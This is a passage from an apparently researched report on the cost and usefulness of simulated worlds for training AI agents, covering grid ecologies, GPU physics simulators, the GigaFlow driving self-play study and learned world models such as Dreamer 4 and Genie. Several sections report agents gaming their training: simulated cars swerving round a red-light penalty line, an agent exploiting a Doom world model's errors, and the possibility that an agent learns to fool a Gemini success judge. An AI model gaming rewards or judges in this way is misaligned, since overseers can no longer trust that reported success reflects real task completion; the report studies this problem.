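Better vision also helped. In an ocean world of 512 × 512 cells, the average population was about 7,200 for blind agents, 10,300 for agents that could see a 3 × 3 patch, and 16,700 for agents that could see 7 × 7. Agents with a 7 × 7 view also killed a neighbour with about 75% of their attacks, compared with 31% for blind agents. Enlarging the view to 9 × 9 added almost nothing. Bejjani and colleagues think distant cells rarely affected the best action, since the agents had no memory with which to plan a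 route.

These worlds are cheap to simulate. A full run of the largest ocean world, with over 60,000 agents, takes about 14 hours on one H100. At $3 an hour, that costs $42, or about $1 for every 3 billion agent decisions. But after more than 100 billion decisions, the agents had learned to find food and attack their neighbours, and the results give no evidence that a grid ten times wider would teach them to reason. The number of successful runs had already reached its maximum at 256 × 256, so it can't be used to tell whether the largest worlds taught the agents anything more.

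### Other learners

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how much an agent can learn in a simple world if its opponent keeps improving. It learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games, and reached a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues use it as an example of computation creating structure, because the rules and the training algorithm are both short, but the trained network contains megabytes of information about openings, tactics and strategy.

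OpenAI's hide-and-seek study (2019) added some physics by having two teams play in a simulated arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders responded by taking the ramps away first. Nobody rewarded the agents for using tools. The simulator stayed the same throughout, but each team's new strategy gave the other a new problem to solve.

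All this moves most of the computation from the environment to the agents. For the small network in the cart-and-pole example, adding an opponent of the same size that chooses actions but doesn't learn raises the total per step from six to eight million operations. An opponent that also learns doubles both the computation and the training experience. AlphaZero also examined hundreds of possible continuations before each move, so its games took far more computation than applying the rules of chess requires. Finzi and colleagues put the total at thousands of hours on Google's AI chips.

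Although some theories attribute human intelligence to the difficulty of living in groups, Richens and colleagues question whether general abilities require other agents. They argue that simple navigation tasks would be enough to teach a solitary agent a predictive model of its world, which could support planning, imagination and much else. If so, a designer could avoid the computation needed to simulate a whole society. But a model of a world without other minds contains nothing about bargaining or deception, so an agent that will deal with people would still need to learn about these elsewhere.

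Competition also tends to teach an agent only the skills that help it win. Playing chess against even the strongest opponent trains AlphaZero only in chess. Self-play makes an agent more skilled in its world, but to develop broader skills, it needs a world with more ways to win.

### Does the agent need a body?

Many researchers in robotics and neuroscience think that general intelligence has to develop in a body. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They point out that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. A body also forces an agent to deal with delays between sensing and acting, which encourages it to predict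 what will happen next.

That every agreed example of intelligence has a body is a weak argument that intelligence requires one, since every example also evolved and runs on living cells. If a body is necessary, it must teach something that an agent can't learn another way.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent can be intelligent without a body. They define intelligence as motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. In their view, most of this requires grounding, meaning that the agent's symbols must be consistently connected to something outside them. A program can get this by acting in a digital environment and observing the results. They imagine a language model told to earn money on the internet, with a human helper to pass identity checks. It could fix other people's code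 for money, see which work pays best, and do more of it.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of embodiment. Ma and Narayanan define it as presence in the physical world, so a simulated robot has no body. Fellous and colleagues explicitly include simulated bodies. Both positions allow for an agent that learns entirely in simulation. Their substantive disagreement is over whether the agent needs a world with physics and a body with sensors and limbs.

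Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. This is reasonable under their definition of intelligence, but it won't satisfy a developer who wants a general agent that can repair a sink. They also concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first from embodiment, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to build.

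A world without bodies doesn't necessarily take less computation to simulate. Earning money online, for example, is hard mostly because of customers and competitors, and simulating them convincingly could easily take more computation than simulating a rigid robot hand.

### No general intelligence from simulation alone

No publicly known system has gained anything close to the human range of abilities from a simulated world alone. AlphaZero is superhuman at board games, the XLand and Kinetix agents can handle new tasks within one family of worlds, and the ecological agents can forage. The AI systems with the broadest abilities all learned from large amounts of human writing, even if they later practised in simulated environments.

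This is only weak evidence that it can't be done, because nobody seems to have tried on a comparable scale. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about 18 million times as many H100-hours as the largest ecological run. Using that much compute on the same grid would probably be a waste. A serious attempt would need a world that kept producing new problems as the agents improved. Nobody has demonstrated one that does so for long without settling into variations on the same few skills.

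Even a simulation that taught general abilities might not produce the agents most developers want. Agents trained in a closed world could invent their own language and customs, but they could not discover English, the rules of accounting or what a particular customer means by "soon". They would have to learn these from people or from things people have made.

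## Hand-written simulators and the price of a simulated step

Nearly all the simulated worlds used to train agents so far are programs written by hand. They are now very cheap to run. A robot can practise for a simulated year on one graphics processor for a few dollars of computation, as long as it touches few things and doesn't need realistic images.

### One step of a physics simulator

Suppose a robot hand is turning a mug on a table, and its neural network outputs a new target angle for each joint. The simulator then has to calculate where the hand and the mug will be a moment later.

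The simulator starts with the forces from the motors, gravity and friction in the joints. It then uses Newton's laws to calculate the acceleration of every rigid part, as if nothing were touching anything else.

Next, the simulator looks for collisions. A scene with 100 objects has 4,950 pairs that might touch, so the program usually sorts the objects into the cells of a grid and checks the exact shapes only for pairs that are close together. Each check takes a few operations for two spheres, but far more for two detailed meshes.

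Working out the contact forces is usually the hardest part. A finger can push the mug but can't pull it, and friction prevents sliding only up to a limit, so the equations change whenever a finger touches the mug or lets go. The contacts also affect each other, since pressing harder with the thumb changes the force on every other finger. The simulator starts with a guess, corrects the force at one contact after another, and repeats this until the errors are small. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant used in NVIDIA's simulator of the same name. It divides the time interval into short pieces and corrects each contact once per piece, which gets closer to the answer for about the same computation.

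The result is still approximate, and the fingers may sink slightly into the mug. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for training robot hands and found none that measured this depth during the motion. More computation wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the laws for perfectly rigid objects are defective. Abuelsamen gives the example of a rod sliding over rough ground, for which the equations have no consistent solution in some positions and several in others.

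Once it has the forces, the simulator updates the velocities and moves everything forward by a short time step. In 1/120 of a second, a ball travelling at 20 metres per second covers 17 centimetres, so it could pass through a thin door without overlapping it at any step. Many simulators therefore compute several physics sub-steps for each decision by the agent. Isaac Gym uses four for a walking robot called ANYmal, and one task in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) uses ten.

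Finally, the agent needs an observation. The joint angles are already in memory, but a camera image requires rendering, which means finding the surface visible at each pixel and working out its colour.

### Thousands of worlds on one chip

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work best when they all do the same operation on different numbers. Simulating one hand and one mug is too little work to use them all. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that a GPU took less time per humanoid robot when it simulated more of them at once. On a single CPU core, each extra humanoid only made the simulation slower.

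The solution is to run thousands of copies of the world in lockstep. *mjlab* (2026) explains how MuJoCo Warp, a simulator from Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, does this. The simulator normally stores the robot's description once and keeps the changing positions and velocities from every copy in a single block of data.

Repeatedly copying data on and off the GPU slows a simulator down, even when the physics runs on the GPU. In earlier systems, the GPU sent the results of each step to the CPU, which calculated the observations and rewards and sent them back to the GPU for the neural network. The network's actions then went back through the CPU to the physics simulation. Isaac Gym keeps the physics, the rewards and the learner on the same GPU, so almost nothing has to be copied. Google's Brax simulator took a similar approach in the same year.

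OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a cube in simulation, using 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs for 30 hours. Makoviychuk and colleagues later got similar results in about an hour on one A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020. At Nebius's list prices of $0.015 per core-hour and $4.50 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's run would cost about $3,800 and the later one about $4.50. For a network with memory, OpenAI's run took 17 hours and theirs about six, a smaller saving of about 80-fold. Makoviychuk and colleagues were testing their own product, on a newer GPU and with a different physics engine, but these differences seem far too small to explain savings this large.

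The speed comes with restrictions. According to *MuJoCoUni* (2026), GPU simulators often support fewer physical features and may need to reserve a fixed amount of memory for contacts. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) describes a MuJoCo Playground task that reserved space for eight contacts per world, all of which the humanoid robot used just by standing still. The speed test had to reserve space for sixteen to leave room for a hand or knee touching the floor.

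### The price of a simulated year

Suppose a GPU computes a million steps per second and rents for $3 an hour, and the agent acts 50 times per simulated second. A simulated year then has 1.6 billion steps, takes about 26 minutes to compute and costs about $1.30. In general, the price is

$26,300 × (steps per simulated second) / (steps computed per second),

where $26,300 is the rent for one GPU for a year. The table applies this to the highest speeds that Makoviychuk and colleagues measured while training agents on one A100.

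| Simulated robot | Motors | Steps per simulated second | Steps computed per second | Price of a simulated year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" | 8 | 60 | 700,000 | $2.30 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 60 | 200,000 | $7.90 |
| Hand turning a cube | 20 | 60 | 150,000 | $10.50 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At $10.50 per simulated year, that would buy 47 million years of practice for the hand.

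Newer simulators aren't obviously faster per GPU, though they often do more. Abuelsamen reports that Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym, runs at over 900,000 frames per second on eight GPUs, with learning included. *LocoMuJoCo* reports 340,000 steps per second for a humanoid, but only with very simple collision shapes. Simpler worlds can run faster. In 2023, the Madrona engine's developers reported 1.9 million steps per second on one GPU for a rebuilt version of OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena. Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game from 2024, lets an agent train on a billion steps in under an hour.

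In December 2024, The Decoder's *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* reported that Genesis, a new open-source simulator, could compute 43 million frames per second, which made it seem much faster than other simulators. At that speed, a simulated year would cost six cents.

Stone Tao, who works on a competing simulator, tested Genesis and found it slower than established GPU simulators on more demanding scenes. On Hacker News, he wrote that he was fairly sure Genesis and its rivals had all run the same scene in the original comparison. He considered that scene useless because it showed a robot arm touching nothing, simulated at low accuracy. He expected the speed to drop significantly as soon as anyone trained the arm to do something.

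A speed figure means little unless you know what the robot was touching, how many sub-steps each frame contained and whether the agent was learning at the time. Even careful comparisons can overstate speed. The tests in *LocoMuJoCo*, for example, follow a common protocol that gives the robot an action of zero at every step.

### 1.6 billion kilometres of driving

The best example of what simulation can achieve when each step takes little compute is GigaFlow, a driving simulator built at Apple (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*). It runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight A100s, and each world has up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. The same neural network controls all of them, with a different mixture of rewards for each, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive into oncoming traffic.

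The physics is minimal. A car is a rectangle with a speed and a steering angle, and a short formula moves it along an arc every 0.3 seconds. The program detects collisions but doesn't compute what happens to the cars afterwards. Each driver gets a list of nearby vehicles, lanes and traffic lights instead of camera images, and the program looks up most of the map information in a precomputed table.

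A full training run took just under ten days and covered a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres. Added up across all drivers, this is 9,500 years of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, or less than $8,000 for the whole run. At $3 per GPU-hour, a year of one driver's experience costs 60 cents, including the computation for learning.

Training for so many steps was useful because some skills appeared late. After a billion steps, the agents drove forward and avoided collisions, but they couldn't reliably merge across several lanes until 100 billion. In another test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge, and the agents needed the full trillion steps to succeed every time. A billion steps cost about $8, so a team that stopped there would have saved very little money, and its agents wouldn't have learned to merge reliably.

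Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the network on outside benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | GigaFlow | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are the most impressive, because those benchmarks use real roads and start from recorded traffic, and GigaFlow had trained on no human driving data. CARLA was less new to the network, which had trained on distorted copies of its maps. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the overall Waymax score themselves, but GigaFlow also had the lowest collision rate, which is one of the underlying measurements.

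The network drove an average of three million kilometres between incidents in its own simulator. Americans drive about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the comparison is poor because all the simulated traffic was copies of the same network with cautious settings, and nobody has shown that the results carry over to real roads.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach with open-source software and a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. They trained two networks for eight to ten days each on one NVIDIA B200. On CARLA's official routes, the networks scored 30 and 29, compared with GigaFlow's 93. The researchers weren't trying to match GigaFlow's scores, and their networks were ten times smaller, had at most a fifteenth as much experience and had never seen CARLA's maps. The networks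 also got no reward for stopping at stop signs, which are rare in Tartu. The one that scored 29 still had about as few collisions with vehicles and pedestrians as GigaFlow, and dropped most of its points by breaking traffic rules and getting lost. This is encouraging for self-play, but nobody outside Apple seems to have confirmed GigaFlow's headline scores.

### What makes a step more expensive

Contacts add to the computation each simulated step needs. The hand in Isaac Gym has about as many motors as the humanoid, but its simulation runs more slowly, probably because the fingers keep touching and releasing the cube. Bodies with muscles are even harder to simulate. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) simulates a human body whose joints constrain each other, as the bones of the shoulder do, and which can touch the ground almost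 anywhere. The number of constraints changes from moment to moment, so a simulator that reserves a fixed amount of memory has to reserve enough for the worst case in every world.

Cloth has many more moving parts than a robot. A tea towel half a metre square, simulated with a point every 5 millimetres, has about 10,000 points, around 400 times the number of rigid parts in a robot hand. If the computation grows in proportion, a simulated year of practice at folding towels costs about $4,000 instead of $10. Stiff fabric also needs shorter time steps, which would raise the cost further.

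The price of simulating a liquid depends mostly on the resolution. A litre of water contains 8,000 particles if they are 5 millimetres apart. Halving that spacing takes about 16 times as much computation, as it does in a weather model. At the 30 cents per simulated second calculated earlier, resolving every eddy in a cubic metre of moving air would cost nearly $10 million per simulated year.

Rendering images can easily take more computation than simulating the physics. Simulating a pole balanced on a cart takes about a hundred operations per step, while rendering even a 64 × 64 pixel image would take 4,096 if each pixel needed only one. The agent also needs a larger network to interpret images, which adds more computation to each step.

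Self-play makes this problem worse because it needs billions of steps. *Pictura* (2026) claims that no earlier driving simulator could supply camera-like views at the necessary speed. It draws the road from the driver's position using only simple boxes and lines, without realistic surfaces. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also uses simplified views, and it reduces the number of steps by having its agent drive and learn to imitate what an expert would have done in the same situations, rather than learn by trial and error.

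How much extra agents add to the cost of experience depends on whether they are learning. A GigaFlow world contains about 75 road users on average, so a simulated year in one world costs about $45. The network learns from nearly all of them, so each year of experience still costs only 60 cents. If only one driver were learning, that driver's year would cost the whole $45, minus whatever was saved by not training on the others.

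### Does the environment or the agent take more computation?

In older systems, running the environment often accounted for most of the cost. At Nebius's prices, the processor cores that OpenAI used for its robot hand would make up 72% of the hourly cost, although some of the processor time may have gone to choosing actions.

The simulator's share of the cost can change within one project. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, ran the game on ordinary processors and the learning on GPUs. When announced in 2018, the project used 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs, so at the same prices the cores would account for about 62% of the cost. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of GPUs used for learning later peaked at 1,536. If the number of cores stayed about the same, the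 game's share of the cost fell to roughly a fifth. The agent received lists of numbers rather than pictures, partly because rendering every frame would have multiplied the computation "many-fold".

One can estimate the environment's share of GigaFlow's training time from a change to the training method. Training took 1.89 microseconds per step when the network learned from every step, and 0.83 when it skipped the 80% of steps from which it had least to learn. Skipping four fifths of the learning therefore saved 1.06 microseconds, so learning from every step took about 1.32 and the rest of the program 0.57. Choosing the actions took about 0.14 of those 0.57 microseconds, which leaves about 0.43 for the environment, or 23% of the time before the change and 52% after it. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the program saves memory by recalculating observations during learning,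 and this estimate counts that work as learning.

In the Tartu experiment, both networks had about 600,000 parameters and trained for about the same time on the same hardware. The simpler one completed 630 years of driving, while the other, a transformer, completed only 57 because transformers compare every observed object with every other, which takes much more computation. Simulating a year of traffic should take about the same time whichever network is driving, so simulation can't have taken much more than a tenth of the transformer's training time.

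For a larger agent, the environment's share of the computation would be smaller still. Each step of Isaac Gym's robot hand task takes about 7 microseconds of an A100's time, including learning. In that time, the chip could do very roughly 7 × 10⁸ FLOP on a large neural network. An agent with 100 million parameters needs about that much to choose one action and learn from it, so a larger agent would take more computation than the hand and its cube. For an agent with ten billion parameters, the environment's share would be about 1%. This supports Cotra's assumption that the environment takes less computation than the agent, at least for large agents in worlds made of rigid objects. The assumption probably fails for cloth, liquids and realistic images unless the agent is very large.

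### The cost of writing the world

When a training run costs $8,000, one engineer's salary is a much larger expense. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as their drivers improved, rare programming errors caused a growing share of the remaining accidents. Some cars seemed to leave the road because the map had gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes. The team had to build tools to find such errors, watch videos of the accidents, fix the program and train again, many times.

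Agents also exploit what the programmer leaves out. In Sisask and colleagues' early experiments, cars took sharp bends at impossible speeds until the team added a limit on friction. Their program represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to run the light by swerving into the oncoming lane to get around the line.

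OpenAI avoided most of this work by using a finished game, Dota 2. Valve, its publisher, had developed the game for over a decade, and the rules alone take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code. OpenAI still supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. A world with the variety of ordinary life would need far more code, which nobody has written.

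## Environments generated by neural networks

A learned world model is a neural network that trains on recordings of an environment to predict what the environment does next. It can learn from the large amount of film people have made of ordinary life, whose variety nobody has reproduced in a hand-written program. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote in presenting its model Genie 2 that a shortage of rich and diverse environments had held back the training of general agents, and suggested using generated ones. This saves most of the programming, but each step takes far more computation than in a hand-written simulator, and it is hard to check that the generated world behaves correctly.

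### From one frame to the next

When a Minecraft player swings a pickaxe at a block of stone, the game's program looks up how hard stone is, works out the damage and draws the result. A learned world model has no record of the stone, so it has to predict a picture of the block breaking from only the recent frames and the player's key presses.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which simulates Minecraft with two networks. A tokenizer compresses each frame of 640 × 360 pixels into 256 tokens, each a short list of numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next frame's tokens from the tokens of recent frames and the latest action. The tokenizer turns the predicted tokens back into a picture, and the dynamics model adds them to its history to predict the following frame.

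The next frame is often uncertain. For example, a monster may or may not come round the corner. A network that made one best guess would blur the possibilities together. Most recent models therefore use diffusion. The network starts with random noise in place of the next frame's tokens and removes the noise over several passes to produce one of the possible frames. A basic version of Dreamer 4 needed 64 passes and produced 0.8 frames per second on an H100. Cutting this to four passes raised the speed to 9.1 frames per second but made the pictures much worse. Hafner and colleagues recovered nearly all the lost quality by training the network to remove noise in larger steps.

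### What the model learns from video

Video is plentiful, but most of it comes without a record of key presses or motor commands. Hafner and colleagues tested how much this matters by training Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video with most of the recorded actions hidden. On two measures of image similarity, actions for only 100 hours gave the model 85% and 100% of the accuracy it would have gained from all the actions. Actions for 10 hours gave it 53% and 75%.

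They also hid every action taken in two regions of the game, a lava-filled underworld and a yellow landscape with black towers. The model learned how actions work in ordinary forests and deserts, and achieved 76% to 80% of the possible gain when it applied this to the two regions. These tests covered only 16 frames at a time, less than a second of play, so they don't show that the model predicts longer-term consequences correctly. But they suggest that a model can learn most of a world from cheap video, and that a developer need only pay for a small amount of labelled experience.

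A model that also learns from written descriptions of videos can generate a world from a sentence. The words "a kitchen at night" make some first frames much more likely than others, and the model fills in the missing details with what usually appears in such videos. It can also combine things that rarely occur together. Waymo (2026), the self-driving car company, shows a generated street of palm trees in the snow. No programmer had to model the trees or the snow, so once the model exists, building another world costs almost nothing.

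### What a generated frame costs

A network does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the computation for one frame is roughly

2 × parameters × tokens per frame × passes.

For a model with 10 billion parameters, 1,000 tokens per frame and four passes, this gives 8 × 10¹³ FLOP per frame. At 24 frames per second, simulating the world takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, nearly 4,000 times the speed of the hardware Sempere assumed for running Minecraft. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, it costs $7 an hour.

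This estimate is probably too low. The same formula gives 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Dreamer 4, whose dynamics model has 1.6 billion parameters and produces 21 frames per second. Yet Dreamer 4 needs a whole H100, and the H100s that trained Grok 4 averaged about eight times that rate, by Epoch AI's figures. The formula leaves out the computation needed to produce the image and process earlier frames, as well as the time the chip spends waiting for data from memory. If the larger model used its chips as inefficiently, it would need 28 of them and cost over $80 an hour. A developer could probably reduce this cost by running many worlds together, as GPU physics simulators do.

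Comparing new frames with earlier ones can become the largest part of the computation. A standard transformer compares each new token with every earlier one to determine which are relevant, a process called attention. After about 25 frames, or one second, these comparisons take as much computation as everything else in a 10-billion-parameter model of typical shape. After a minute, the history contains 1.4 million tokens and the comparisons take over 50 times as much computation as everything else.

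Hafner and colleagues avoid most of this by letting only one layer in four attend to earlier frames, which doubled the speed and slightly improved the pictures. In those layers, each token attends only to tokens at its own position in earlier frames. The same design would cut the comparisons in the larger model to around 1% of the total. But the model would still have to store its history, which is one reason generated worlds have short memories. One minute of history could take some 280 gigabytes, more than three H100s can hold.

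Google hasn't said how large its recent Genie models are. The first Genie, from early 2024, had 11 billion parameters, so the example above may be a reasonable guess, but later versions could be much larger. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the official description of the newest model, gives no price either. The nearest published price is for Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, a Google model that makes short, non-interactive videos. Atlas Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 Pricing* lists it at $0.10 per second at 720p, or $360 an hour. This is the price to customers, and the computation itself may cost much less.

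| Environment | Price of a simulated year |
|---|---|
| Rigid robot hand turning a cube, hand-written simulator | $10.50 |
| Folding a tea towel, hand-written simulator | $4,000 |
| Dreamer 4's version of Minecraft | $25,000 |
| 10-billion-parameter model, chips used well | $60,000 |
| 10-billion-parameter model, chips used as in Dreamer 4 | $730,000 |
| Google's non-interactive video at list price | $3.2 million |
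| Every eddy in a cubic metre of air, hand-written simulator | $10 million |

Generating a frame takes almost the same amount of compute whatever the frame shows, because water, cloth or a crowd takes the same number of tokens as an empty room. A learned world model is therefore a very inefficient way to simulate a rigid hand, but it could be an efficient way to show a kitchen full of steam and wet towels, if the agent only needs them to look and move roughly right.

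Adding agents is expensive because each one needs its own stream of pictures. GigaFlow simulated 9,500 years of driving for less than $8,000, but generating the view from every driver's seat would cost $570 million, at $60,000 per year of driving.

Generated worlds also weaken Cotra's assumption that the environment takes much less computation than the agent. If an agent with 10 billion parameters reads all 1,000 tokens of each frame, acts and learns from the result, it uses about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP per frame. Generating the frame takes 8 × 10¹³ FLOP, so the environment accounts for about 57% of the total computation.

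### Training an agent inside Dreamer 4

Practice inside a learned model is only useful if the skills work outside it. Minecraft is a good test of this because researchers can train an agent in a generated copy and then put it in the actual game. Hafner and colleagues tasked Dreamer 4 with finding a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The player has to gather wood, make progressively better tools and dig deep underground. The agent never played the actual game during training. Its only data from the game was the 2,541 hours of recordings, which logged paid players' actions and achievements.

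Training had three phases. The world model first learned to predict the recordings. Hafner and colleagues then added small networks that copied the players' actions and predicted when a player would complete a task, such as crafting a pickaxe. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each rollout started from a recorded situation and continued with generated frames, and the agent earned a reward whenever the model predicted that the task was complete. The world model stayed fixed during this phase, and only the small networks that chose actions and estimated future rewards kept learning.

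They then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new random world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in seven (0.7%). VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI that learned by imitating 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got further than making sticks. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on large amounts of text and images, imitated the same recordings as Dreamer 4 and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

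Comparing Dreamer 4 before and after its practice in the generated world is a fairer test of the effect of practice than comparing it with the Gemma agent, which started from a different network. Practice made Dreamer 4 faster and more successful, with the largest gains on the hardest items. This is good evidence that an agent can learn something useful from a generated world. But the agent was still a poor player, and it relied on a list of intermediate tasks that people had written.

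Nobody needs a learned world model to replace Minecraft, because the game takes so little computation that running it surely takes less than generating it. The previous version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds within 100 million steps of play in the game itself, about 1,400 hours. It used no human recordings, but its controls for crafting were simplified. Hafner and colleagues want to use learned world models for robots, because practice on real robots is slow and can be dangerous. They trained another version of their model on robot videos, and people could steer an imagined arm to lift objects and move a towel. This tested the generated pictures, but not whether a real robot could learn from them.

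### From Genie 3 to Genie 4

Dreamer 4 simulates only the environments in its recordings, whereas Google's Genie models generate many different ones. Genie 2 did not preserve whatever had been out of view for about 10 seconds and was too slow for real-time use, according to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025). Parker-Holder and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025) presents a successor that runs at 720p and 24 frames per second. They say its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes and its visual memory extends back up to one minute.

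Google opened Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in January 2026 through a web service. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026) reported in *Project Genie* that each world was limited to 60 seconds. Genie 4 followed on 27 October as a preview for selected testers. It adds sound and more realistic motion, and users can change a world by typing while they explore it. The Indian Express reported that Genie 4's scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit. That limit presumably refers to Genie 3's one-minute memory.

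On 18 November, Google's *Genie 4 is now available* announced that subscribers could use the new model and extended Genie 3 sessions from 60 seconds to three minutes. Genie 4 sessions are shorter. Google DeepMind describes "a few minutes" of interaction, but Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) cites the official model page for a current limit of about one minute. Genie 3 is therefore the better choice for longer runs, although Genie 4 is more realistic.

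Two minutes is enough to practise grasping a cup or changing lanes, but not to cook a meal or find a diamond. Short rollouts may also limit what an agent learns about its world, since Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can achieve one-step goals perfectly without knowing how its environment works. The user can link several worlds, but an agent that left a pan on the stove in one might not find it in the next.

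The agent also has few actions to choose from. Parker-Holder and Fruchter let an agent walk around Genie 3's worlds to pursue simple goals, but bigger changes, such as new weather or a new character, came from typed instructions that the agent didn't necessarily give. Hafner and colleagues couldn't compare Dreamer 4 with Genie 3 because Genie 3 offered only camera movements and a single "interact" button. With those controls, an agent might learn to find its way around, but it is unlikely to learn manual skills such as chopping an onion.

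### Game players and cars

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in video games using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a version of Gemini, Google's main language model, and it learned mostly from recordings of people playing ordinary games. It succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to human players. It could also act in worlds generated by Genie 3 and improve there by learning from its own attempts. But it already knew how to play before it entered those worlds, so this result provides little evidence about what an agent could learn from generated worlds alone.

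Waymo has adapted Genie 3 for testing its driving software. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, but those miles include few tornadoes and perhaps no elephants. Genie 3 has learned what such things look like from videos unrelated to Waymo. Waymo trained the model further to produce both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Engineers can also start from a real drive and simulate what would have happened if the car had not given way.

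Waymo's announcement includes impressive examples but no measurements of their accuracy. Elephants are common in ordinary video but very rare in lidar recordings, so the model has to infer how laser pulses would reflect from one. When a Waymo car gave way in a recorded drive, the recording doesn't show what the other driver would have done if the car had kept going, so the simulated outcome depends on the model's prediction of that driver's behavior. Long scenes are expensive to simulate, and their quality is hard to maintain. Waymo uses a more efficient version of the model for them but hasn't published what it costs.

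### How generated worlds go wrong

The model predicts each frame from earlier ones, so small errors carry forward and the world tends to drift. A wall may slowly change colour or a road become wider. Developers reduce this drift by adding noise to the earlier frames during training, so that the model learns to cope with imperfect ones. Why such errors accumulate, and how fast, is a general problem for agents in situations unlike their training data. Google DeepMind says drift in Genie 4 becomes more noticeable in long sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves through a scene.

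Generated environments also forget objects. In Oasis, a generated version of Minecraft from 2024, players who looked straight up at the sky found a new world when they looked down again, because the view of the sky contained no information about where they had been (Willison 2024). Dreamer 4 has a memory of 9.6 seconds, six times as long as that of Oasis, but a hand-written game can store a chest for years as a few numbers. Items in Dreamer 4's inventory sometimes change even while the player is looking at them.

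A model can also predict what usually happens instead of the result of the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues asked people to carry out 16 tasks, such as building a small wall, inside generated versions of Minecraft. People could complete 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4 but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis. After they placed a few blocks, Oasis often added a whole structure they had not built, presumably because players in its training videos usually kept building. An agent practising in Oasis would learn that it can complete a wall by placing only a few of the blocks.

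Generated physics is least reliable where training data are sparse, much as weather emulators struggle with record storms. Dreamer 4 generated Minecraft's underworld poorly when its training included no video from there. For a household robot, the data are likely to be sparse for accidents. Videos of pouring are common, but people rarely film a glass breaking in someone's hand and almost never record the forces involved.

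Reinforcement learning makes all these errors more harmful, because it searches for whatever earns the most reward, including ways to exploit the model's mistakes. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a neural network's simulation of the game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all, but these did not work in the actual game. Making the model's predictions more random helped, because the agent could no longer rely on any particular error.

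Dreamer 4 has two protections against this. First, the agent's reward falls if it strays far from what the human players did. This keeps it in situations that the model predicts well, but probably limits how much it can improve on the human players. Second, the world model trains on a random sample of the recordings, while the action-copying network trains on selected successes. If the world model had learned mainly from successes, it might have predicted success whatever the agent did. Hafner and colleagues call such predictions "optimistic generations".

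Even recognising success is harder in a generated world. In simple research environments, SIMA 2's developers could check the position of a cube directly. In commercial games, they used a program to search pop-ups and menus for text showing that the task was complete. For tasks with no easy automatic check, five people judged each video. A world made by Genie has no stored cube to check, and its text is often illegible. Google's demonstrations therefore use Gemini to judge from the frames whether each part of a task has succeeded. An agent in training could learn to produce scenes that Gemini wrongly judges as successes, as well as exploit Genie's physics.

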